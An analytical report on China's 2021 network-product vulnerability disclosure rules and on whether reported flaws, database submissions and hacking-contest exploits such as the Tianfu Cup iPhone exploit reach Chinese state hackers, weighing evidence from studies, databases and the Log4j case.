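# China's Vulnerability Disclosure Rules and the Debate over a State Zero-Day Advantage

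## What do China's 2021 rules require, and how have researchers responded?

Since 1 September 2021, China has required companies that make software or hardware to report security flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) within two days of learning about them. The requirement comes from the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities ("the 2021 rules", or RMSV in some English sources). MIIT issued them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. Their stated aim is to get flaws fixed and to prevent security risks. Critics abroad argue that the rules also give the state's hackers early access to unfixed flaws. The leading critics are Microsoft and two researchers, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, who wrote for the Atlantic Council,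 a Washington think tank.

### From discovery to fix

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to log their activity, had a severe one from 2013 on. Its volunteer developers had accepted a feature that let Log4j look up data on other servers while writing a message. An attacker who got the right text into a log, for instance by typing it into a Minecraft server's chat, could direct Log4j to their own server and make the machine run code from there. Such text and code together form an *exploit*, a means of using a vulnerability.

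The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) gives the fullest chronology. The Board was a panel of officials and industry experts that the US Department of Homeland Security had set up to study major incidents. On 24 November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, emailed the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit behind Log4j. He described the flaw, pointed to the faulty code and included a demonstration exploit. Apache was the *vendor*, the company or project that makes a product and can fix it. Until a fix came out, the flaw was a *zero-day*, a vulnerability that the vendor does not know about or that has no fix yet.

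Chen was following *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder tells the vendor first and publishes only after the vendor has had time to release a fix. The amount of time varies. *Dragon tails*, an Atlantic Council study (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2022), gives the example of Google, whose researchers wait 90 days before they publish, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw.

Apache's developers worked on the fix in the open, as volunteer projects often do, and posted a test version on 6 December. Three days later Chen wrote again to say that people were discussing the flaw on WeChat. BoundaryX, a Chinese security company, had posted a partly redacted picture of an exploit there. The Board thought BoundaryX might have worked out the flaw from the test version but could not confirm it. Apache brought its release forward to 10 December. Attacks followed at once, and within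 five days the network company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts a second.

For those 16 days, a few people knew how to break into an enormous number of machines whose owners had no official fix. The dispute over China's rules is about who else gets this kind of knowledge, and how early.

### The rules, article by article

The rules have 16 articles, which Scott and colleagues reprint in full in machine translation. Article 2 lists three groups within China's territory: vendors of "network products", which include both hardware and software; network operators; and organisations or individuals who find, collect or publish vulnerabilities.

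The dispute centres on a duty in Article 7. A vendor that discovers or learns of a vulnerability in its product must verify it immediately and submit it within two days to MIIT's platform, the NVDB. The platform opened on the day the rules took effect, according to SESEC, a European project on Chinese standards. The submission must include the product's name, model and version, and the flaw's technical characteristics, harm and reach. The article does not list an exploit among the required contents. The platform then passes the information simultaneously to CNCERT/CC, the national incident-response centre, and to a notification centre under the police ministry. Article 3 also provides for real-time sharing among the departments in charge.

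The vendor must also repair the flaw "in a timely manner", with no specific deadline. The draft that MIIT put out for comment two years earlier, which appears in DigiChina's *Chinese Rules for Managing Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Published in Draft Form* (2019), gave vendors 90 days to produce a patch or other protective measure for a product, and five days to warn users and report to MIIT. The final text shortened the deadline for telling the ministry and dropped the one for the fix. Industry associations had instead urged MIIT to follow the international standards on coordinated disclosure in the *Joint industry letter on Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Administrative Regulation* (2019), which DIGITALEUROPE published.

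Much of Article 9, which governs publication, would be familiar to security researchers anywhere. Finders may not publish before the vendor has a fix, exaggerate the danger or use a flaw for extortion. More unusually, a finder who thinks early publication is necessary must consult the vendor and report to MIIT and the police ministry, which publish the flaw themselves after an assessment. During "major national events", nobody may publish without the police ministry's consent. Nobody may give undisclosed details to organisations or individuals abroad, other than the product's vendor. The Review Board observed that the clause on national events does not appear to stop a researcher from telling the vendor, but could lengthen the time during which the state knows of a flaw and the public does not.

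English-language accounts have often misread these provisions. Article 6 encourages people who find a vulnerability to notify the vendor, and Article 10 encourages them to report it to any of four state platforms, one of which belongs to the Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence service. Duan and Xie (2021), in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, list both under "encouraged activities", apart from the legal obligations. Vumetric's *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (2021) wrongly states that anyone in China who finds a vulnerability must tell the government. Chinese researchers may also still report to foreign companies, because an exception in Article 9 lets them tell the vendor directly, wherever it is based, as Vumetric correctly notes.

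Researchers are free not to report a flaw to the state, but MIIT can still learn of it through the vendor. The vendor's duty to report starts "upon discovering or being informed" of the flaw (Mok 2021, *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*), so a researcher who tells only a Chinese vendor still triggers that vendor's two-day deadline. The researcher's choice matters mainly when the vendor falls outside Article 2, but Scott and colleagues point out that the text does not make explicit how the rules apply to a multinational with offices in China, or how severe a flaw must be before the duty applies.

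The rules also create problems for foreign bug bounty platforms, which collect flaws from researchers and pay them on behalf of companies. In The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*, Katie Moussouris, a pioneer of such programmes, warned that platforms wishing to keep their Chinese contributors might have to hand their reports to MIIT, which would amount to "a backdoor straight to the Chinese government". Her fear goes beyond what the text requires, since the two-day reporting duty in Article 7 names only vendors. But because a foreign platform is not the vendor, Article 9, read strictly, forbids Chinese researchers to send it undisclosed flaws at all. Moussouris also objected that a central store of unfixed flaws is a valuable target for other countries' spies, a risk for any government that copies the idea.

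Articles 12 to 15 leave penalties largely to the Cybersecurity Law of 2016. Amendments to that law took effect on 1 January 2026. The amounts below follow the translation in *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. RMB 10 million is about $1.5 million.

| Who | Main duties under the 2021 rules | Penalties since January 2026 |
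|---|---|---|
| Vendors | Verify and fix flaws, report to MIIT within two days, inform users | Warning first; RMB 50,000–500,000 for refusing to comply or causing harm; up to RMB 10 million for the gravest consequences |
| Network operators | Verify and fix flaws in their own systems | RMB 10,000–50,000 possible at once; up to RMB 10 million for the gravest consequences |
| Those who find, collect or publish flaws | Keep to the limits on publication; register collection platforms | RMB 10,000–100,000 possible at once; up to RMB 1 million, closure of websites or loss of licence in serious cases; up to RMB 10 million for the gravest consequences |
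| Anyone | Do not use flaws to attack networks, or help others to | Up to RMB 1 million and 15 days' detention, where the act is not a crime |

The amended Cybersecurity Law still tells vendors to report vulnerabilities "in accordance with regulations", so the two-day deadline is unchanged. Some commentary, such as Allcom's *China's New Cybersecurity Law Demands Faster Incident Reporting From Companies*, holds that the amendments also changed reporting, and mentions disclosure "within minutes". Those deadlines apply to incidents, meaning attacks or failures that have already happened, and ThreatCluster's *China Implements New Cybersecurity Regulations in 2026* traces the incident-reporting system to separate measures in force since November 2025. The law firm Greenberg Traurig also concludes in *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* (2026) that existing obligations stayed the same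 and the penalties rose. A vendor that fails to report now risks a fine of up to twenty times the old maximum of RMB 500,000. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) still list the 2021 rules as current law in *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide for practitioners.

On paper, Article 32 of the same law allows the cyberspace authorities and "relevant departments" to use information they obtain through cybersecurity work only to safeguard cybersecurity. Read plainly, that forbids them from passing flaws to state hackers. But the specific penalty for breaking this rule is internal discipline, and it is not obvious that the intelligence services count as relevant departments.

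### Alibaba and the ministry

The rules were less than four months old when MIIT appeared to punish a company for late reporting. On 22 December 2021 the *21st Century Business Herald*, a Chinese business daily, reported that the ministry had suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud on sharing cyber-threat information for six months. Other outlets, including The Hacker News (2021), relayed the story. ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability* quoted the Chinese report as saying that the company had not told the telecommunications authorities about Log4j promptly. Alibaba Cloud replied that Chen had gone to Apache "according to industry practice" and that it had not at first understood how serious the flaw was (Caixin Global, *Alibaba Concedes It Was Slow to Report Software Bug*, 2021).

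Article 7's two-day reporting duty probably did not bind Alibaba, because it covers a vendor's own products and Log4j was Apache's. Under the article, a company that finds a flaw in an upstream component must notify the component's maker immediately, and Chen had done so. According to Cybersecurity Help's *Chinese authorities suspend deal with Alibaba for failing to report Log4j flaw*, the *South China Morning Post* also read the rules as only encouraging reports on other people's software. The Review Board saw one way the two-day duty could apply, which was through any of Alibaba's own products that contained Log4j. On that reading, Alibaba missed the 26 November deadline by 17 days.

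MIIT may not have relied on the rules. An anonymous source told Scott and colleagues that the ministry more probably invoked a clause in its contract with Alibaba, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported the same, though Scott and colleagues thought the rules "equally applicable". The punishment seems to fit the contract better, because the rules' penalties for vendors are correction orders, warnings and fines, not the suspension of a partnership. Alibaba was also in wider trouble with the government, which had fined it $2.8 billion for monopolistic conduct that April.

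The Board found no official explanation, and MIIT did not answer its question about sanctions. Instead, in July 2022, an attaché at the Chinese embassy in Washington read out a statement on the ministry's behalf. The statement called Alibaba's discovery of the flaw and its report to the software's maker "worthy of recognition".

The Board also searched classified and unclassified government information and industry data for signs that anyone had used the flaw before it became public. It found two days of activity, starting on 1 December, which a technology company judged consistent with tests of Chen's demonstration exploit. It found no other use before 9 December by anyone, including Chinese state groups.

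The dates do not show that China had early notice of the flaw, though people sometimes cite this case as evidence that it had such notice and did not exploit it. By the embassy's account, Alibaba told MIIT on 13 December, three days after Apache's fix. Reuters, as cited by ZDNet, reported that a third party had told the ministry on 9 December, the day the flaw became public. If those dates are right, MIIT had no head start to exploit, and the case is very weak evidence of what the state does when it gets one. The attaché took no follow-up questions, so the 13 December date rests on the Chinese government's word.

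Chen had followed sound practice and his employer had apparently suffered for it, but the Board worried more about the effect on future researchers. Robert Silvers, who chaired the Board, told reporters that China's silence on the matter had increased concern that its system would discourage people from reporting flaws to software developers, according to CyberScoop's *DHS Cyber Safety Review Board found no evidence China knew of Log4j*.

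### Did reports to foreign vendors dry up?

Scott and colleagues tested that worry. Chinese researchers matter a great deal to foreign vendors. On one bounty platform, they earned $4.2 million from US firms in 2021, 10 percent of all payments. Scott's team collected the public credits that five vendors give to people who report flaws: 14,740 records from Apple, 4,355 from Microsoft, 3,307 from Red Hat, 1,363 from VMware and 335 from F5. They matched the credited organisations to countries and looked for a fall in Chinese credits in July 2020, when a draft of the related Data Security Law came out; in July 2021, when the government published the rules; and in September 2021, when the rules took effect.

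Apple and VMware showed no significant change, and F5 had credited no Chinese organisations. At Red Hat, Chinese credits fell sharply in April 2017, long before any of the three dates. Only Microsoft's data showed a break at one of those dates. Its Chinese credits dropped from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July and stayed near that level. A statistical model fitted to the earlier months, using credits from outside China to estimate what would otherwise have happened, predicted about 27 Chinese credits a month after the break. The actual average was about 11, a shortfall of 61 percent (95 percent interval: 37 to 86 percent).

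Qihoo 360, a Chinese security firm, accounts for nearly all of the drop in Chinese credits. It had 691 of the 1,090 Chinese credits before July 2020 and 11 afterwards. On 5 June 2020, the US Department of Commerce had put Qihoo on its Entity List, which restricts American trade with the companies named. Among the other big contributors, Tencent's reports fell away a few months after July, while Baidu's and Alibaba's had faded by early 2019. Two smaller Chinese firms more than doubled their reports. Microsoft had changed its bounty payments in the same period, but researchers elsewhere kept reporting the kind of flaw Qihoo specialised in. The researchers concluded that the US listing was the main cause.

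That seems right, and MIIT's June 2019 draft gives another reason to doubt that July 2020 measures a reaction to the rules. The draft already included a duty to report to the ministry, so anyone whom that duty would deter could have read about it a year earlier.

Some of Qihoo's work may also have continued to appear without its name. When Chinese credits fell, credits with no identifiable country rose by a similar amount and stayed high for about five months. Scott and colleagues suggest that Microsoft was working through a backlog of Qihoo's reports and chose not to name the source.

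The study is weaker evidence about the period after September 2021. Its averages and totals for Microsoft imply that the data run for about 20 months after the break, to early 2022, roughly half a year after the rules took effect. Vendors often publish flaws months after receiving a report, so many of those published in that half-year were probably reported before the rules took effect. The study allows for a delayed effect but can exclude a large, immediate collapse for these vendors.

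### Reporting in the United States and the European Union

The United States has no general duty like that of Article 7, so vendors and researchers can choose whether to tell the government about unfixed flaws. According to Scott and colleagues, as of 2022 federal agencies had to run programmes through which outsiders could report flaws in government systems, and the Justice Department had said that it would not charge researchers who act in good faith. The government keeps some zero-days for its own use. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, officials review serious flaws that agencies have found and decide whether to tell the vendor or keep them for offensive operations. Public documents do not make clear what happens to flaws that the government learns of through information-sharing with companies.

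The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) gives vendors a shorter reporting deadline than China's rules do. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, and a fuller notice within 72 hours, to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Under the Act as adopted, this duty starts on 11 September 2026.

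The two systems differ most in what triggers a report. The EU requires one only when an attacker is already using the flaw, whereas China requires one once the vendor knows about it, so MIIT can receive flaws that no attacker has found. Moussouris's objection to central stores of unfixed flaws still applies to the EU, because a vendor may have to report a flaw before fixing it, but the EU's store should be much smaller and less valuable to a spy.

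## Do reported vulnerabilities reach state hackers?

*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) makes the main argument that reported vulnerabilities reach state hackers. It uses laws, membership lists and the databases' own websites to reconstruct a path from a vendor's mandatory report to organisations that hack for the Chinese state. It does not follow any particular flaw along that path, and the evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

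### The path of a mandatory report

If a Chinese company finds a flaw in an industrial controller it makes, Article 7 of the 2021 rules requires it to report the flaw to the NVDB within two days. Cary described the submission form in The Record's *Vulnerability laws create ‘bug bounties with Chinese characteristics’*, but would not say how he had obtained it. The company must identify the product, state whether anyone else knows about the flaw, and explain exactly how to trigger it. It can also upload a demonstration exploit if it has written one. Even without an exploit, exact instructions for triggering the flaw would save a skilled attacker a good deal of work.

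The flaw would go into one of the NVDB's five databases, which cover general network products, industrial control systems, Chinese-made technology for government use, internet-connected vehicles and mobile apps. Only Chinese nationals with a Chinese phone number can log in, between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Beijing time, so outsiders know little about what happens inside. Cary and Del Rosso found a user guide whose screenshots suggest that some users can read some of the reports, but could not tell which ones can. They also found membership lists for four of the five databases. Of the 103 companies listed, 48 also report flaws to a separate Ministry of State Security (MSS) database. These firms could pass information from one system to the other. Whether they do is unknown, because the lists name the NVDB's contributors but not its readers.

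Article 7 also provides for the next step, in which the NVDB passes vulnerability reports to CNCERT/CC and the police ministry. Sharing with the police ministry is the shortest documented path from a vulnerability report to a part of the state that hacks. Cary and Del Rosso cite testimony to a US commission that the ministry breaks into the systems of targets inside China. CNCERT/CC is the more important recipient for espionage abroad.

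CNCERT/CC runs the CNVD, a database to which companies and researchers voluntarily report vulnerabilities. Under its charter, the CNVD shares these with "technology collaboration organizations", which are supposed to use the information in their security services. These partners include the Beijing office of the MSS's 13th Bureau, a Shanghai Jiao Tong University centre that researches the attack and defence techniques of advanced hacking groups, and Topsec, a military contractor that Cary and Del Rosso connect to the hack of the American insurer Anthem.

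The charter and the membership list are good evidence that bodies that do offensive work receive CNVD data, but they do not quite establish that those bodies receive the mandatory reports. Article 7 names CNCERT/CC as the recipient, not the CNVD, and CNCERT/CC could in principle keep the ministry's reports separate from what it sends its partners. Cary and Del Rosso assume that it does not, which is a reasonable inference about an organisation whose job is to circulate warnings.

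The final step, that vulnerabilities shared with partners are used in attacks, is also an inference. Cary and Del Rosso write that organisations with ties to offensive hacking "would be negligent if they did not utilize their access". They cite Microsoft's observation that Chinese groups used more zero-days after the rules took effect, but a national total cannot show where any one zero-day came from.

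Access to unfixed flaws makes the MSS likely to use them. American officials keep some of the flaws that US agencies find, and it would be odd if the MSS had unfixed flaws delivered to its Beijing office and never considered attacking with them. It is harder to tell how useful the flaws still are when they arrive. Cary and Del Rosso compare vulnerabilities to raspberries because "they go bad fast", and a vendor that reports its own flaw may already be working on the fix. An attacker who gets the report third-hand may have only days to use the flaw before the fix comes out, and somewhat longer against owners who are slow to install it. The channel's usefulness depends on the delay at each step and on how many reports concern products that foreign targets use, but neither figure is public.

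Some later accounts omit the uncertainty. The USCC, a US congressional commission, lists as a key finding in *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) that the MSS "exploits vulnerabilities submitted to the Chinese government". The commission also states that researchers must report every flaw to the government before telling the vendor, which the rules do not require.

### The intelligence ministry's own database

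The MSS has a more direct source of flaws that does not depend on the 2021 rules: the CNNVD, a different database from the CNVD. *China's Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications* (Moriuchi and Ladd, 2017), a study for the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, found that the CNNVD shared a building, a floor and phone numbers with the China Information Technology Evaluation Center (CNITSEC), an office of the MSS. Anyone who submits a flaw to the CNNVD is giving it to an intelligence service, so there is no need to prove that partners passed it on.

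Private companies supply the CNNVD with vulnerabilities as "technical support units". Their number grew from 15 in 2016 to 151 in 2023. According to Cary and Del Rosso, a company in the top tier must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. It must also give early warning of at least ten critical flaws that it sees attackers using. The lower tiers have lighter quotas. Cary and Del Rosso applied the quotas to the membership list and calculated that the companies together must employ at least 1,190 researchers and submit at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical.

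They write that the researchers "provide" these flaws each year, but they did not count any submissions. The totals are what the MSS would receive if every firm exactly met its quota, an average of about 13 flaws per firm. The real number could be far higher, or it could be lower if the MSS tolerates firms that fall short or if several firms submit the same flaw. Outsiders cannot check because the CNNVD's public entries do not credit the firms.

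The CNNVD received 2,227 reports in the first week of February 2021, according to a CNNVD bulletin that Beijing Normal University (北京师范大学, 2021) circulated. Only 99 concerned flaws in products, while the rest concerned weaknesses in particular organisations' systems. At that rate, the database would receive about 5,100 product flaws a year, more than two and a half times the computed minimum. One week is a small sample, but it makes the minimum look plausible.

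Some of the companies that supply flaws to the Chinese state also employ very good researchers. *From World Champions to State Assets*, published in War on the Rocks, analyses Chinese researchers' reports to the bounty programmes of Apple, Google and Microsoft. It finds that the main contributors are a small group who work for the companies that pass the most flaws to Chinese state bodies.

The network has kept growing and had hundreds of support units by 2024, according to 古 (2026), *国家信息安全漏洞库发布新一期名单 360获评核心级技术支撑单位*, an article on the Chinese news site Huanqiu. That year the CNNVD picked ten of them for a new "core" tier, which now has eleven members. One is Qihoo 360, the firm whose credits at Microsoft collapsed after the US put it on the Entity List. The article praises the firm for a steady supply of original flaws of medium and high severity, and says Microsoft has repeatedly thanked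 it for flaws it found with AI agents. A firm can evidently supply the MSS and still report to an American vendor. But the article gives no dates, so it doesn't show which of them heard first, which is what matters for security.

Cary and Del Rosso judge that the MSS "almost certainly" evaluates the vulnerabilities it receives this way for offensive use. That seems right, given who runs the database and what is asked of its suppliers. But their judgment concerns a partnership scheme that began before 2021 and would continue if the disclosure rules were repealed.

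### Late entries and altered dates

The best-known evidence of how the MSS has handled the CNNVD is also older than the rules. Moriuchi and Ladd studied 17,940 vulnerabilities that became public between September 2015 and September 2017 and later appeared in both the CNNVD and its American counterpart, the NVD. The CNNVD was usually faster, listing vulnerabilities after an average of 13 days, compared with 33 for the NVD. They then looked for exceptions and found 268 vulnerabilities that the NVD had listed within six days but the CNNVD had taken more than 28 days to list.

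About 43 percent of the exceptions had a high severity score, compared with a third of all vulnerabilities. Moriuchi and Ladd calculated a 0.016 percent probability that so large a difference would arise by chance. They saw the same pattern within batches from a single vendor. The CNNVD took 42 days to list the minor flaws in a group that Cisco announced on 5 April 2017, and 148 days to list the more serious ones. It also took 57 days to list a Microsoft Office flaw, and during that time suspected Chinese hackers used it against analysts at Russian and Central Asian financial firms. The entry contained no extra analysis that might have explained the delay.

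Moriuchi and Ladd concluded that the MSS was probably checking serious flaws for their usefulness in its operations before it let the CNNVD publish them. The batches are fairly good evidence that serious flaws went through a separate process. The researchers' test of 32 flaws exploited by malware linked to Chinese state hackers is less convincing. The CNNVD published only one of these before the NVD did, when its usual record predicted about 13, but it listed 30 of the 32 within six days, a delay too short to be of much use for spying. They also checked 13 flaws used by the Equation Group, hackers associated with the US National Security Agency, and found that the NVD had published 11 of them first. The simplest explanation is that the NVD publishes important flaws quickly, whoever exploits them.

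Later summaries of the study tend to omit that every flaw in its main sample was already public when the CNNVD's delay began. Microsoft had released its Office fix on the day it announced the flaw. Late publication could leave Chinese users who relied on the CNNVD exposed for longer, but it could not create a zero-day. Cary and Del Rosso describe the research as showing that the MSS probably passed serious flaws to its hacking teams and delayed their disclosure. The delays are consistent with that, but they are not evidence that the MSS knew of the flaws before the public did.

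The CNNVD's reaction was more incriminating than the delays. *China Altered Public Vulnerability Data to Conceal MSS Influence* (2018), Recorded Future's follow-up study, reported that the CNNVD had changed the publication dates of 267 of the 268 late entries. The new dates were 57 days earlier on average and roughly matched or preceded the NVD's. The CNNVD had also backdated 72 of 75 more recent late entries, which the company had not yet publicly identified. The analysts checked some of the ordinary entries and found no changes. Somebody at the CNNVD must have repeated the analysis to find the late entries and hide the delays.

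The analysts saw "no other logical explanation" than an attempt to hide the MSS's evaluation of flaws. But officials may instead have been embarrassed that their database had been slow to warn the public about serious flaws. Either way, the episode is a good reason to distrust the CNNVD's published dates.

### The missing industrial flaws

Cary and Del Rosso also looked for effects of the 2021 rules in the CNVD's public output. Its section on industrial control systems, which run things like factories and power stations, published a few hundred flaws a year from 2018 to 2020 but only ten in 2022. Cary told The Record that the drop came in the summer and autumn of 2021, just as the rules arrived. The CNVD's total output fell as well.

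The two researchers give explanations that are hard to reconcile. In their summary, they write that the CNVD was probably waiting for fixes before it published, which would be innocent and even good practice. Later they argue that waiting should only have delayed the entries, because if MIIT had told the vendors about the flaws, the vendors would have released fixes and the entries would have followed. They therefore suspect that MIIT was not telling the vendors. A foreign company they do not name similarly said that it was submitting its own flaws to the NVDB but hearing nothing back about flaws others had found in its products, while reports from China had dropped significantly.

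Waiting for fixes probably does not explain the whole fall. Industrial equipment can be slow to fix, so a backlog could account for part of the gap in 2022, but ten entries in a full year is very few. The CNVD also does not seem to have held back unfixed flaws in general. CNVD's *信息安全漏洞周报* (2022), a weekly bulletin from that December, counted 614 newly collected flaws and labelled 463 of them, or 75 percent, as zero-days. The proportion was the same in CNVD's *信息安全漏洞周报* (2025), a bulletin from May 2025. CNVD may use the label loosely, and it can count a flaw without publishing the details. Still, these figures would be surprising if the database took in flaws only after vendors had fixed them.

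A more mundane explanation fits at least as well. Companies that had voluntarily reported industrial flaws to the CNVD now had to report them to the NVDB, which publishes nothing, and many may have seen no point in reporting twice. Cary and Del Rosso themselves note that the mandatory system undercuts the voluntary ones, and they suspect the agencies are competing for control.

This would complicate their main argument. If MIIT shared industrial flaws with CNCERT/CC, and CNCERT/CC entered them in the CNVD, then at least the fixed ones should eventually have appeared there. They may be missing because MIIT kept them to itself, in which case the MSS office in Beijing was not getting them through the CNVD. Or the CNVD may have sent them to its partners without publishing them, as critics fear. The public data cannot show which explanation is right.

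Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* (2025) makes the same inference more broadly. The report says that the CNNVD has many more support units than in 2021, while disclosures to vendors and the wider security community keep declining, and concludes that more flaws are going to the state instead. It gives no figures for the decline, which could have other causes, as the drop in Qihoo's reports to Microsoft did.

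### What foreign companies hand over

A handful of foreign firms appear on the NVDB's list of companies that submit flaws in their own industrial products. In 2023, Andy Greenberg of *WIRED* asked six of them what they were sharing. D-Link and Phoenix Contact denied giving the Chinese authorities information about unfixed flaws. Most of the others said they shared only fairly harmless details, and gave them to other governments or to their customers at the same time. If so, the Chinese state gained little or no head start from these firms, though they have an obvious reason to play down what they share.

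Cary told The Record that at the foreign company he and Del Rosso spoke to, the local branch had decided to comply. He doubted that the largest firms follow the rules exactly. He had no inside knowledge of Microsoft but would be "astounded" if it had joined without some workaround, such as giving as little information as possible. He thought Microsoft and Apple matter too much to the Chinese economy for regulators to force them. His doubts weaken the claim in *Sleight of hand* that China now has "near total collection" of the flaws discovered there, since Microsoft's and Apple's products are among those a foreign intelligence service would most want to break into.

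Companies with American parents have a further reason for caution. Linklaters' *US China tech between an IT rock and a hard place* interprets the two-day duty as covering US groups' Chinese subsidiaries. Those subsidiaries may also have to comply with American export controls on cybersecurity items, which carry criminal penalties, and the law firm thinks it would be hard to satisfy both sets of rules in two days.

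### The defensive case

Mok summarises the rules as meant to get flaws fixed and help users take precautions. Devin Thorne, a critic, wrote in The Strategist's *China’s vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first* that they also provide a framework for emergency response.

A security company normally learns of a flaw when it becomes public or when somebody attacks one of the company's customers. Cary and Del Rosso write that if every security company in China could read the NVDB's reports, each could create rules to detect attacks before a fix existed, which would be a considerable advantage over the American system. They could not confirm that the companies have this access. The ministry's mobile-app database also has a team that helps developers repair flaws, which should be useful in an industry with many poorly secured products.

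They still doubt that defence is the only motive. Citing data from the security company Mandiant, they put the average time from report to fix at nine days in 2018–2019, too short for a government to do much defensive work. The short window also limits attackers, which partly weakens their argument, but an attacker needs only one good target in that time, while a defender has to reach everyone who uses the product.

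The CNVD routinely passes on warnings. In one week of May 2025, its staff notified banks, insurers and energy companies of three cases, sent telecoms operators another three, and had CNCERT/CC's regional branches check and deal with 623 cases at important local bodies. This work helps defenders, but the same reports can also be used for offensive purposes. When Cary and Del Rosso asked CNCERT/CC for comment, it referred them to its press-release page.

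CNITSEC, the MSS office behind the CNNVD, has since set up a sharing scheme with clearer terms. Under its 2025 charter, *国家网络威胁信息汇聚共享技术平台（CNTISP）企业参与章程（试行）*, Chinese security companies contribute signs of foreign hacking that they have detected, check their own networks for what others have found, and can use one another's data. The charter covers traces of attacks and does not mention sharing unfixed flaws. The lists that Cary and Del Rosso gathered in 2023 remain the most specific public evidence of who can read about those flaws.

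## Do hacking contests and private researchers supply state operations?

Hacking contests could be a better source of flaws for state hackers than the reporting databases. A vendor's report to MIIT may describe a flaw in an industrial controller rarely used outside China, and it need not include an exploit. Contestants bring working exploits for iPhones, Windows and other products used worldwide.

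### Pwn2Own and the Tianfu Cup

The best-known contest, Pwn2Own, began in Vancouver in 2007. The Zero Day Initiative, part of the security company Trend Micro, now runs it and announces the targets and prizes in advance. Contestants look for flaws beforehand, then have a few minutes to break into a fully updated device. The audience can see that an exploit works but isn't shown how. Winners give the details to the organisers, who pass them to the vendor and normally give it 90 days to release a fix before they publish.

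Chinese teams came to dominate the event. Benincasa (2024), in *From Vegas to Chengdu*, a study for ETH Zurich, calculated that their share of the prize money rose from 13 percent in 2014 to about 80 percent in 2017, when they took the first five places. That September Zhou Hongyi, the head of Qihoo 360, called such successes abroad "imaginary" and argued that the hackers and their knowledge should stay in China. Late that year the government told Chaitin, a Beijing security company that had competed at Pwn2Own, to stop entering foreign contests. Chaitin then promised to prioritise reporting flaws to the CNNVD, the MSS's database. In 2018 the government barred all Chinese teams from foreign contests. The Conversation's *A Chinese hacking competition may have given Beijing new ways to spy* treats the ban as a response to Zhou, though the order of events doesn't prove that he persuaded the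 government.

Nobody tried to break into an iPhone or a Google Pixel at Pwn2Own in 2022 or 2023, which Benincasa blames on the ban. That ended a 15-year run of attacks on Apple products at the contest. But the run had continued for about three years after the Chinese teams left, so their absence is probably only part of the explanation.

The domestic replacement, the Tianfu Cup, opened in Chengdu in November 2018 with similar rules. According to *The Tianfu Cup*, a press account circulated on an Australian mailing list, the organisers of the 2021 contest named 16 targets in July and gave each team three five-minute attempts at a target in October. Eleven entrants broke into 13 of the targets. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, DeSombre (2022) counted 30 successful demonstrations against American products that year, 40 percent more than at Pwn2Own.

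DeSombre told the commission that flaws found at Chinese contests go to the government before the vendors hear of them. Benincasa thinks it "highly likely" that the Tianfu Cup's exploits reach the MSS, but could not establish whether the organisers worked with the Western companies whose products they used as targets. The public evidence that contest exploits are passed to the state is mainly one case with well-established dates and some leaked messages.

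### The iPhone exploit and the Uyghurs

At the first Tianfu Cup, Qixun Zhao of Qihoo 360 won $200,000 for an exploit he called Chaos, which took full control of an up-to-date iPhone through the Safari browser. Apple fixed the main flaw about two months later, on 22 January 2019.

In the meantime, hackers were using the flaw to attack iPhones. Google's researchers had found a group of hacked websites that attacked any iPhone that visited them. In August 2019 they published an analysis of five sets of exploits from these sites, one of which relied on the flaw from the contest. Press reports then identified the targets as Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority from north-western China, and connected the hackers to the Chinese government. MIT Technology Review's *How China turned a prize-winning iPhone hack against the Uyghurs* (2021) added that American officials had traced the attack to the contest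 and concluded that Chinese intelligence quickly received Zhao's exploit and used it.

The dates fit that account very well, but could be a coincidence. A Google researcher independently found the same flaw and reported it to Apple on 6 December 2018, less than three weeks after the contest, so the attackers could also have found it on their own. The American officials thought the attackers had Zhao's actual exploit, which would rule out independent discovery, but they have not published their evidence. Zhao denied any part in the attacks and told the magazine he could not remember who had received his code.

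Sources also disagree about how long the campaign lasted. Apple said the attacks went on for two months, and MIT Technology Review matches this to the period between the contest and the fix. But Apple was describing all of the websites' activity, and Google believed that the hackers had been at work for at least two years. The hackers also had other zero-days, which Apple fixed on 7 February 2019, the date given in Schneier's *Massive iPhone Hack Targets Uyghurs*. The contest therefore seems to have added one exploit to an operation that already had several. A handover from the contest is still the most likely explanation for how the hackers got that exploit.

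### Hong Kong, and the search for a third case

Google reported another attack in November 2021. Hackers had planted exploits for Mac computers on the websites of a Hong Kong media outlet and a pro-democracy labour and political group. When Google found the attack that August, Apple had not yet fixed one of the flaws they used in an older version of the Mac's operating system. Pangu Lab, a Chinese research team, had presented that flaw at conferences in April and July. Google thought the attackers were probably state-backed, but did not name a state.

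The Pangu case is weaker evidence of a supply route than the iPhone case. Pangu had described the flaw in public talks, so the attackers didn't need a ministry's help, only to follow Chinese security research and exploit the flaw before Apple fixed it.

In *How China's Cyber Ecosystem Feeds Off Its Superstar Hackers* (June 2024), Uren counted these as the only two known examples of attackers using a flaw soon after someone showed it at a contest or conference. He noted that both sets of victims belong to what the Communist Party calls the "Five Poisons", the groups it regards as the main threats to its rule. That suggests a domestic-security purpose, although exploits used against foreign governments may be harder to trace to a contest.

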